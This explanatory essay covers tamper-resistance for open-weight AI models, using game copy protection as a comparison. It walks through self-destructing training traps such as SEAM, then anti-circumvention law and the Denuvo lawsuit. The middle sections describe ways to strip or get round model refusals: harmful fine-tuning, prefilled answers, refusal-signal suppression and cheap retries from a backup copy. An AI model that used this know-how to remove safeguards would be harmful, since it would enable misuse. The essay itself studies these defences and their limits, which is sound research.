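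A working crack took more than two months, and one for the European version took another month. The group that finally succeeded thanked the programmers for the challenge. The comparison with the previous game is encouraging, especially since Dodd thinks a famous game with difficult protection attracts more effort from crackers. But this is only one game, and he admits that the effect on piracy is extremely difficult to measure.

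The crackers never removed all the checksums. Dodd's best guess is that they changed the game to get past the disc check and then restored the original code in memory, so that later checks passed. If he is right, the checks still worked but read unaltered code, as in the attack by Wurster and colleagues.

The protection took one programmer three or four weeks, less than 2% of the game's programming time. It also made each test disc take about three hours to prepare instead of two, and made bugs much harder to find. Dodd worried most that the protection would go off for a paying customer. Testers had to visit every place that could trigger it, wait, and check that nothing had happened. Dodd also kept a switch that could remove the whole system before release.

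### A trap in the way weights respond

Guards are instructions in a program, so they run whenever the program does. A developer can't hide a guard in a model's weights to inspect training as it happens, because weights are only numbers and an attacker who fine-tunes the model does all the calculations with their own software. The developer can, however, choose weights that respond badly to harmful training.

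Henderson and colleagues tried to find weights that would get stuck. If θ stands for all the model's weights, and θ<sub>*k*</sub> for the weights after *k* steps of simulated harmful fine-tuning, their method, in simplified form, minimises

*L*<sub>profession</sub>(θ) − average of *L*<sub>gender</sub>(θ<sub>*k*</sub>).

Here *L* is the model's error on a task. The first term keeps the model good at identifying professions, and the second keeps it bad at identifying gender even after an attacker has begun to train it. When Henderson and colleagues simulated no steps of the attacker's training, the protection had no effect, but simulating 16 steps was enough to resist real attacks of up to 1,000 steps. They also had to prevent the model from always giving the wrong answer, since an attacker could reverse it to get the right one.

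Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, went further with a method called SEAM. A model trained this way should lose its general abilities, not just fail to learn the harmful task. SEAM minimises the sum

*L*<sub>unlearn</sub> + α*L*<sub>refuse</sub> + β*L*<sub>trap</sub>

where α and β set the importance of the last two terms.

*L*<sub>trap</sub> connects harmful training to general damage. For any set of examples, the gradient *g* shows how each weight affects the model's error, and a training step moves the weights a short distance in the opposite direction to reduce that error. The trap term is the cosine of the angle between two gradients:

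*L*<sub>trap</sub> = cos(*g*<sub>harmful</sub>, *g*<sub>harmless</sub>).

A cosine of 1 means that the gradients point the same way, so training on harmful examples also helps with harmless ones. A cosine of −1 means that they point in opposite directions. If an attacker takes a small step of size η to reduce the harmful error, the harmless error becomes approximately

new error ≈ old error − η × |*g*<sub>harmful</sub>| × |*g*<sub>harmless</sub>| × cosine.

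If both gradients have length 2, the step size is 0.1 and the cosine between them is −0.5, one step raises the error on harmless tasks by 0.1 × 2 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.2. Each further step makes the model worse at those tasks as long as the directions stay opposed.

*L*<sub>unlearn</sub> makes harmful answers less likely before any attack, so an attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model in the process. *L*<sub>refuse</sub> trains the model to refuse harmful questions, which also keeps it stable. When Wang and colleagues left out the refusal term, the model became almost useless before any attack. Without the unlearning term, attacks did less damage, and without the trap term they did hardly any.

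Other researchers have built related traps. According to Wang and colleagues, CTRAP simulates a single step of harmful training and teaches the altered model to produce fixed, meaningless output. SDD makes good answers less likely during harmful fine-tuning. Token Buncher protects against harmful reinforcement learning, in which an attacker rewards the model for the answers they want.

### What the tests found

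Wang and colleagues tested SEAM mainly on Llama 2, a chatbot model with 7 billion parameters. They attacked it with 1,000 harmful examples over 250 steps and varied the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. The table gives averages from 20 runs. An automatic classifier scored harmfulness, and general ability is the average score on four standard tests. Before the attacks, both models scored 5% for harmfulness and about 51% for general ability.

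| Learning rate | Ordinary model: harmfulness | Ordinary model: ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 47.3% | 51.7% | 2.6% | 47.9% |
| 0.00005 | 77.5% | 50.6% | 3.1% | 42.7% |
| 0.0001 | 78.8% | 49.8% | 0.2% | 25.8% |
| 0.0002 | 79.5% | 50.2% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

After weak attacks, the SEAM model remained mostly intact and still refused to help the attacker. Strong attacks lowered its performance to roughly the level of guessing, and it answered questions with long strings of commas and words such as "to" and "the". Adding harmless examples to preserve the model's abilities did not make the attack succeed.

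The results for other models were less clear-cut. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if harmfulness exceeds 10% while general ability stays above 30%. By that definition, one attack succeeded on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters (17.5% harmfulness and 40.4% ability), and another succeeded on a model with 8 billion (12.6% and 35.5%). Both models were still far less harmful than the unprotected versions, which scored more than 77% for harmfulness under the same attacks. One slow attack on Llama 2 reached 9.9% harmfulness, just below the limit. Wang and colleagues leave attacks designed to get round the trap, and tests on very large models, for future work.

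### Attacks that never set off the trap

SEAM's trap responds to harmful training, so an attacker who doesn't train the model may never set it off. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (ICML 2026) tested this on a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model with a self-destructive safeguard, a model that had learned safe behaviour during its main training, and the more capable Qwen3.5-9B.

The researchers used two kinds of attack that made the models much more likely to answer harmful questions. In one, they gave the model malicious instructions and wrote the beginning of its answer. In the other, they suppressed the internal signals associated with refusing. The first doesn't change the weights, and neither uses the repeated training steps that are meant to trigger the trap.

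Wang and colleagues had found the same weakness in SEAM. An attack that directly removed the refusal signal succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 99% on the unprotected model. Training SEAM on more varied refusals reduced this to 36%. Kuo and colleagues included this kind of attack in a model's safety training, which made both the attack and harmful fine-tuning less successful. Developers can therefore close some of these gaps, but a trap against fine-tuning also needs other safeguards.

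*Safeguarding Language Models via Self-Destruct Trapdoor* (2026) instead describes a trap that goes off while someone is using the model. The method replaces some of the weights with values that leave ordinary answers unchanged. When the model starts to produce harmful text, these values make a number grow too large for the computer to handle, and the calculation fails. This gave competitive protection against jailbreaks in five families of models. However, the trap relies on details of how the computer does arithmetic, and someone with their own copy of the model can choose the software that does that arithmetic.

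### The attacker's backup

Wang and colleagues tried to repair a model after it had collapsed. They trained it 50 times over on 10,000 examples, but its general ability rose only from 24.5% to 25.8%. They concluded that recovery might take as many resources as training a new model. But an attacker with a backup can start again from it with different settings instead of repairing the collapsed copy.

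If each example is no longer than those in the attacks on TAR, the attack with 1,000 examples uses at most about 2 million tokens and would cost about $1.50 at the same price. Trying 100 combinations of settings would cost about $150. The trap is therefore valuable mainly if it makes every affordable attack fail. A relocker can ruin a safecracker's only chance, but destroying one copy of a model adds very little protection.

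An attacker can also spot the collapse by asking the model one question and getting gibberish, whereas a Spyro pirate might have had to play for hours to find out that a crack had failed. By the standards of Tan and colleagues, such an obvious failure is a crude response to tampering. A model that gave fluent but wrong answers would waste more of an attacker's time, though it would also be much more dangerous to someone who damaged it by accident.

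### What happens to honest users

Most people who fine-tune a model want to improve it at a legitimate task, and a model that fails when they alter it could waste weeks of a company's work. Early research hardly tested for this. Henderson and colleagues left most of the question to later studies, and Tamirisa and colleagues tried fine-tuning TAR on economics.

Wang and colleagues tested more kinds of honest use and found little damage. After fine-tuning, SEAM was about as good as the ordinary model at sorting news stories (89.7% compared with 90.0%) and answering medical questions (51.8% compared with 51.2%), and slightly worse at school mathematics (17.3% compared with 18.8%). Fine-tuning it on 2,000 harmless questions that sounded sensitive didn't reduce its general ability. The model didn't collapse even when one in five training examples was harmful, although that attack used a fairly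 low learning rate.

Adding SEAM to the Llama model with 8 billion parameters lowered its score for general ability from 61.5% to 55.2%, even before users changed the model.

Legitimate training that resembles an attack may also trigger the trap. A company might train a model on abusive messages to help its moderators recognise them, and the gradients from those messages don't depend on the company's purpose. When Wang and colleagues built a trap using only half of their categories of harm, training on the other categories still made the model collapse. This helps against attacks the developer didn't anticipate, but makes it harder to predict which legitimate projects will trigger the trap.

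Accidental collapse is easier to notice than what usually happens now. Hossain and colleagues warn that honest developers can weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to and may deploy the result without noticing, whereas nobody would deploy a model that produces only commas. But the model's original developer would have to warn users about the trap and help them diagnose failures. Dodd could switch off his protection before the game went on sale if it proved unreliable, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot switch it off after release.

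## Anti-circumvention law behind weak technical protection

A developer whose checks and traps fail on someone else's computer may hope for help from the courts. Since the late 1990s, film studios, console makers and sellers of copy protection have been able to use anti-circumvention law, which forbids people to break a technical lock on a copyrighted work or to supply the tools for doing so. A court can punish someone for breaking even a weak lock.

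### The treaty and section 1201

The international rule is Article 11 of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) Copyright Treaty, which governments adopted in Geneva in December 1996. It requires member countries to have laws that adequately protect authors, and give them a workable remedy, when someone circumvents an "effective" technological measure. The rule covers only measures that authors use in exercising their copyright and that restrict acts neither the author nor the law permits. Article 11 doesn't mention circumvention tools or define "effective", so each country had to settle those points itself.

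The United States adopted an anti-circumvention law in 1998, when the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) added section 1201 to its copyright law. The section treats access controls differently from copy controls. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17* distinguishes the two, with access controls being those that prevent people from getting at a work without permission. An e-book that opens only with a password has an access control, and one that anybody can open but nobody can print has a copy control.

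| Type of lock | Breaking it | Supplying tools to break it |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Illegal | Illegal |
| Copy control | Not covered | Illegal |

According to *§ 3.02 Digital Millennium Copyright Act*, Congress left the gap on purpose so that people who had lawfully acquired a work would keep their right to fair use, such as copying a short passage for a review. But in practice they may need a tool that nobody is allowed to sell them.

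A tool is illegal if its maker designed it mainly for circumvention, if it has little other commercial use, or if its seller markets it for circumvention. The ban also covers services and parts of tools, and giving a tool away counts as supplying it.

Under U.S. law, reproduced in the Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, a measure "effectively controls access" to a work if, in normal operation, a user needs information or a process authorised by the copyright owner to get at the work. The measure doesn't have to be strong. If a publisher encrypts a novel with the password "1234", a reader still needs the password, so guessing it without permission could be illegal.

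The European Union's 2001 copyright directive also requires member states to ban both circumventing technical protection and trading in tools for doing so. A separate directive on computer programs has a narrower rule against distributing, or possessing for commercial purposes, tools whose only intended purpose is to get past the protection.

Anyone injured by a violation of section 1201 can sue and choose statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act or tool instead of proving a loss. A person who violates the section wilfully and for financial gain can also go to prison for up to five years for a first offence.

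### How far the courts have taken it

In *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes* (2000), eight film studios sued the publisher of a hacker magazine for posting DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs, on its website. The defence argued that the DVD cipher could not be an effective control because it used short 40-bit keys and a teenager had helped to break it. Judge Lewis Kaplan rejected this argument, reasoning that if the law covered only unbreakable protection, it would exclude the measures that needed legal support. He ordered the magazine to remove the program and to stop linking to copies elsewhere, and an appeals court upheld the order in 2001.

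The studios' clear legal victory over one publisher did not make DVDs any harder to copy, and DeCSS remained available on other sites. Norwegian prosecutors also charged Jon Johansen, the teenager who had released the program, but courts there acquitted him twice in 2003.

Other companies tried to use section 1201 against competitors. Lexmark's printers would not print until they had exchanged codes with a chip in the toner cartridge. Static Control sold a chip that gave the right codes, so other firms could supply refilled cartridges. Lexmark argued that the exchange controlled access to the program that ran the printer. An appeals court rejected this argument in 2004. It compared the exchange to a lock on the back door of a house with no lock on the front, because anyone who had bought the printer could read the program directly from its memory.

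In the same year, Chamberlain, a maker of garage-door openers, lost a case against Skylink, which sold a universal remote control that worked with them. The court held that section 1201 applies only when the access is reasonably related to copyright infringement, and Chamberlain's customers were entitled to use the software in the openers they had bought.

Courts in California don't require that connection. The appeals court for the western states rejected the requirement in 2010, in a case about a program that played the online game *World of Warcraft* automatically. It also held that the publisher's anti-cheating software controlled access to the live game world, which players could reach only through the publisher's servers, but not to the code on players' own disks, which they could read freely.

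Most defendants never reach an appeal. In February 2024 Nintendo sued the company behind Yuzu, a program for playing Nintendo Switch games on a computer. Yuzu did not include the keys that decrypt the games, but it used keys that users had copied from a console. About a week later the company agreed to pay $2.4 million and close the project. The settlement left open how a court would have ruled after a trial. Yuzu's source code was public, so other programmers soon published their own versions. In May Nintendo had the code-sharing site GitHub remove more than 8,500 copies, but it could not recover the code that people had already saved.

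### Denuvo sues an unknown cracker

On 14 September 2026, Denuvo brought a similar claim against voices38, the anonymous cracker who had been removing its protection from games. The complaint, filed in a federal court in northern California, lists 26 games, from *FIFA 20* to *Resident Evil Requiem*. Van der Sar believes this is the first time Denuvo has sued a cracker in an American court.

Denuvo does not own the copyright in any of these games, so it cannot sue for copyright infringement. None of the publishers joined the lawsuit. But Denuvo's whole business is selling protection, so it argues that the cracks injure it directly, which is all section 1201 requires of a plaintiff.

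The company wants damages and, according to VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026), an order against cracking its protection in "any past, present, or future video game". The list of games was already out of date when Denuvo filed it, because voices38 had since cracked *Persona 3 Reload* and *Star Wars Outlaws*. If a court counted one violation for each listed game, the fixed damages would come to at most

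26 × $2,500 = $65,000,

although a court that counted each release or download separately could award much more.

Denuvo knew the cracker voices38 only by a Discord account, a Reddit account and seven profiles on Valve's Steam platform. It first asked the three companies for help. Van der Sar reported in *Denuvo Asks Court to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Reveals Crypto Transactions* that Valve and Reddit refused to share user data without a legal order and Discord didn't reply. Denuvo then asked the court for permission to demand the data, including payment histories and everything voices38 had posted on Reddit.

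Judge Haywood S. Gilliam Jr. thought Denuvo's requests went too far. *Denuvo gegen Voices38* (Frank, 2026) describes how the judge told Denuvo on 8 October either to justify each of its 46 requests or to adopt a much narrower model. Denuvo cut them to nine, one for each account, and dropped the demands for payment data, login records and posts. The judge approved the nine requests on 16 October.

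The answers were of little use. Discord's record was for a deleted user and had no email address, phone number or internet address. Reddit raised eleven objections, including one based on the constitutional right to free speech, and handed over nothing. Valve supplied records for seven accounts, but Van der Sar reported in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto* that they had seven different email addresses and various billing names. The billing and login data pointed to Germany, Brazil, India, Kazakhstan and the United States, among other countries. Somebody had deleted one of the accounts on the day the judge approved the requests.

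At the start of December, Denuvo still did not have a name for the person it was suing. A plaintiff in a federal court normally has 90 days to deliver the complaint to the defendant. Denuvo's time would run out in mid-December, so in November it asked for 90 more days. It wants to pursue leads from the email and internet providers, a private file-sharing site, and the cryptocurrency addresses that voices38 publishes with each crack. Much of this would need new permission from the court or help from foreign authorities.

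### What the lawsuit deterred

The clearest effect was on people whom Denuvo had not sued. A member of DenuvOwO, which had bypassed the protection on more than 60 games before it disbanded, said that the lawsuit was a concern, and the piracy forum CS.RIN removed links to the group's releases. *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an* (Sobiraj, 2026) suggests that the group decided not to take any risks. These reports rely on messages from members, so the group may have had other reasons to disband, but the timing suggests the lawsuit probably contributed.

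The group's knowledge survived after the group disappeared. PlayGround.ru's *Похоже, группа DenuvOwO прекратила существование* ("DenuvOwO appears to have ceased to exist") describes the group's tool as open source, and a forum user quoted by Sobiraj suspected that every release contained the code.

Voices38 wrote on Reddit that "everything will continue as normal". No new cracks appeared for several weeks, but voices38 then released cracks for *Atomfall* and two *Demon Slayer* games in October and for *Phantom Blade Zero* in November. Denuvo could still benefit from an order against voices38 without knowing the cracker's identity. Van der Sar expects that an order would make it easier to get accounts and download links removed, and that a ruling in Denuvo's favour might frighten other crackers.

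Denuvo had done better in 2018 against Voksi, a 21-year-old in Bulgaria who founded the cracking group Revolt. The company worked with the police there. According to TechPowerUp, they seized his computer and he promised to give up piracy at once. USgamer's *Anti-Tamper Software Maker Denuvo Files Lawsuit Against DRM Hacker Voksi* reported that the group had also shut down. So the law can stop a skilled cracker in another country if the local police can identify them and are willing to act. By 2026, however, other people had the skill to crack Denuvo's protection.

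### Are weights a copyrighted work?

Section 1201 protects locks on copyrighted works, so a developer who wanted to use it would first have to show that the model is a copyrighted work, and whether it is one remains unsettled. US copyright covers original work by human authors, but a computer sets a model's weights by repeating an automatic calculation. The high cost of training doesn't help the developer, because the Supreme Court ruled in a 1991 case about telephone directories that hard work alone does not earn copyright.

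The WIPO treaty protects a collection of data if someone's selection or arrangement of it is an intellectual creation, but the protection does not extend to the data itself. A developer could argue that people made many creative decisions in training the model, such as which texts to use and what a good answer looks like, but nobody chose the individual weights or put them in order. The treaty also excludes mathematical concepts as such. The case for protecting the programs that come with a model is stronger, since copyright clearly covers software.

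### Does a refusal control access?

Even if weights are copyrighted, refusal training is an odd sort of access control. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can read, copy and run the whole file without a key or password. Refusals restrict some of what the model will do, as Lexmark's exchange of codes restricted what its printers would do. The Lexmark ruling is therefore a serious obstacle for a developer who wants to treat refusals as an access control on the weights.

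The developer could argue instead that the refusal controls access to the harmful answers, but copyright probably does not cover what the developer most wants to keep from the attacker. Copyright protects how information is expressed, and a method of growing a virus is a procedure, which anyone may describe in their own words. An answer written entirely by a model may not have copyright at all, since it has no human author.

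A permissive licence could also weaken a claim under section 1201, because removing a lock counts as circumvention only if the copyright owner hasn't authorised it. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people modify the model and publish the result. Users could reasonably claim that this includes permission to remove the model's refusals.

A developer can write a stricter licence. Meta's acceptable-use policy for Llama 3.2 (2024) forbids users from intentionally circumventing or removing safety measures. Users who do so can't claim that Meta gave permission, but the policy doesn't make the model's refusals an access control under anti-circumvention law. Meta could still sue for breach of the licence if it knew who had broken it.

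The law fits some ways of protecting a model much better than others.

| Arrangement | What the attacker does | Would section 1201 probably apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training in a downloadable model | Changes weights that are already readable | No |
| Filtered training data | Teaches the model something new | No, because there is no lock to break |
| Separate filter program | Deletes it and runs the model without it | No, if the model works without the filter |
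| Encrypted weights with a key from the developer's server | Extracts the key or the decrypted weights | Yes, if the weights or the encrypted software are copyrighted |

The encrypted model resembles a DVD, and a court that followed *Reimerdes* would consider it irrelevant that the attack needed only a cheap circuit board. Anti-circumvention law would therefore add the most protection to releases that are no longer really open-weight.

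### The 2024 request and later laws

The Librarian of Congress can exempt certain uses from the ban on breaking access controls. Every three years, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, the Librarian considers whether the ban is hindering lawful uses of particular classes of works. In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for an exemption to test generative AI models for bias and other faults.

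The Register advised against the requested exemption, and the Librarian agreed. The researchers' main difficulty was that companies could close their accounts for breaking the terms of service, which an exemption from section 1201 would not have prevented. The Register also doubted that some common techniques, such as jailbreak prompts, were circumvention. She accepted that the research was important but thought that Congress or other agencies might be better placed to help. Since the request was mainly about models on companies' servers, the decision is only indirect evidence of how the law treats safeguards in downloaded weights. The next exemptions are due in 2027.

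Lawmakers can also write rules that don't depend on copyright. California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 covers hidden marks that identify images, video and audio as AI-made. A large provider that licenses its model must require licensees to keep the model's ability to add these marks, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has removed this ability. From January 2027, a 2025 amendment also bars websites that host models from knowingly offering one that leaves out the required marks.

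A UK bill introduced in 2025 targeted harmful models more directly, proposing up to five years in prison for possessing, making or supplying an AI model optimised to produce child sexual abuse images. Neither measure is a general ban on removing refusals, but both show how a legislature could write one by defining the safeguard or the dangerous model itself, regardless of whether anyone owns the copyright in the weights.

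### Whom such a law would reach

The effect of a penalty depends on the chance of facing it:

expected penalty = chance of being caught × size of the penalty.

A company that offers a stripped model to the public under its own name is almost certain to be caught. For an anonymous hobbyist with a one-in-fifty chance of being identified, the $65,000 calculated for voices38 becomes an expected loss of only $1,300. That might still discourage someone who strips models for fun and earns nothing from it.

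Website owners are easier to reach with legal threats, because they have staff, bank accounts and a reputation to lose. GitHub removed the copies of Yuzu after a letter from Nintendo, and a similar letter could make Hugging Face close the few accounts that supply a large share of stripped models. The makers of one-command stripping tools would also have to stop or hide. The law's possible effect on these hosts and toolmakers supports the system view.

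The law would do the least to stop the people developers worry about most. Someone planning a biological attack already risks life in prison, so another five years for altering a model would make no difference. A ban might occasionally help the police by letting them arrest someone before an attack, but they would first have to discover what was happening on a private computer.

Anti-circumvention law is also hard to enforce against people abroad, though they can be arrested if they travel. In 2001 the FBI arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer who had come to Las Vegas to give a talk. He had worked on a program, sold online by his employer, that removed the restrictions from Adobe's e-books. Prosecutors later dropped the charges against him, and a jury acquitted his employer. A model's developer would usually need a foreign court's help to act against someone abroad, and that country's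 government may see little reason to help if its own companies publish models with weak safeguards.

### The cost to security research

Earlier the same year, a team led by Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten withdrew a paper on the weaknesses of several digital watermarks for music. The music industry had invited people to attack the watermarks, then warned the team that publishing the results could lead to a lawsuit under the DMCA. The team presented the paper a few months later, after going to court. *Anti-Circumvention*, a note from Vanderbilt University's law school, raises the broader concern that stronger copyright may start to hold back the technology it was supposed to encourage.

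Section 1201 has narrow exceptions for research. People who study encryption must have obtained their copy lawfully and tried to get permission before circumventing the protection. A court also considers whether they have suitable training or work in the field, and whether they published their results in a way that helps infringers. This exception would not cover someone testing a model's refusals, because refusals are not encryption. Another exception covers security testing with the permission of the computer's owner, a condition that researchers can easily meet by testing a downloaded model on their own machine.

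Sharing the tools is riskier, because the exemptions granted every three years cover only people who break a lock, not those who supply the tools to do it. The exception for security testing covers tools only if testing is their sole purpose. If refusals counted as access controls, Hossain and colleagues would have to convince a court that TamperBench, their collection of attacks on safeguards, was a testing tool, even though an attacker could use the same code.

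Safeguards for AI models need research by outsiders more than most locks do. Outsiders found the weaknesses in TAR. A developer who could threaten them with a lawsuit might keep claiming high tamper resistance only because nobody dared to check it. Criminals would still test the safeguard in private.

A law written for AI could reduce this risk by penalising those who knowingly offer models stripped of their safeguards to the public, while allowing researchers to remove safeguards and share their methods with one another. It is harder to decide whether the law should let researchers publish working attack code. Other teams need the code to repeat the experiment, but once it is public, a beginner with an AI agent can run it too.
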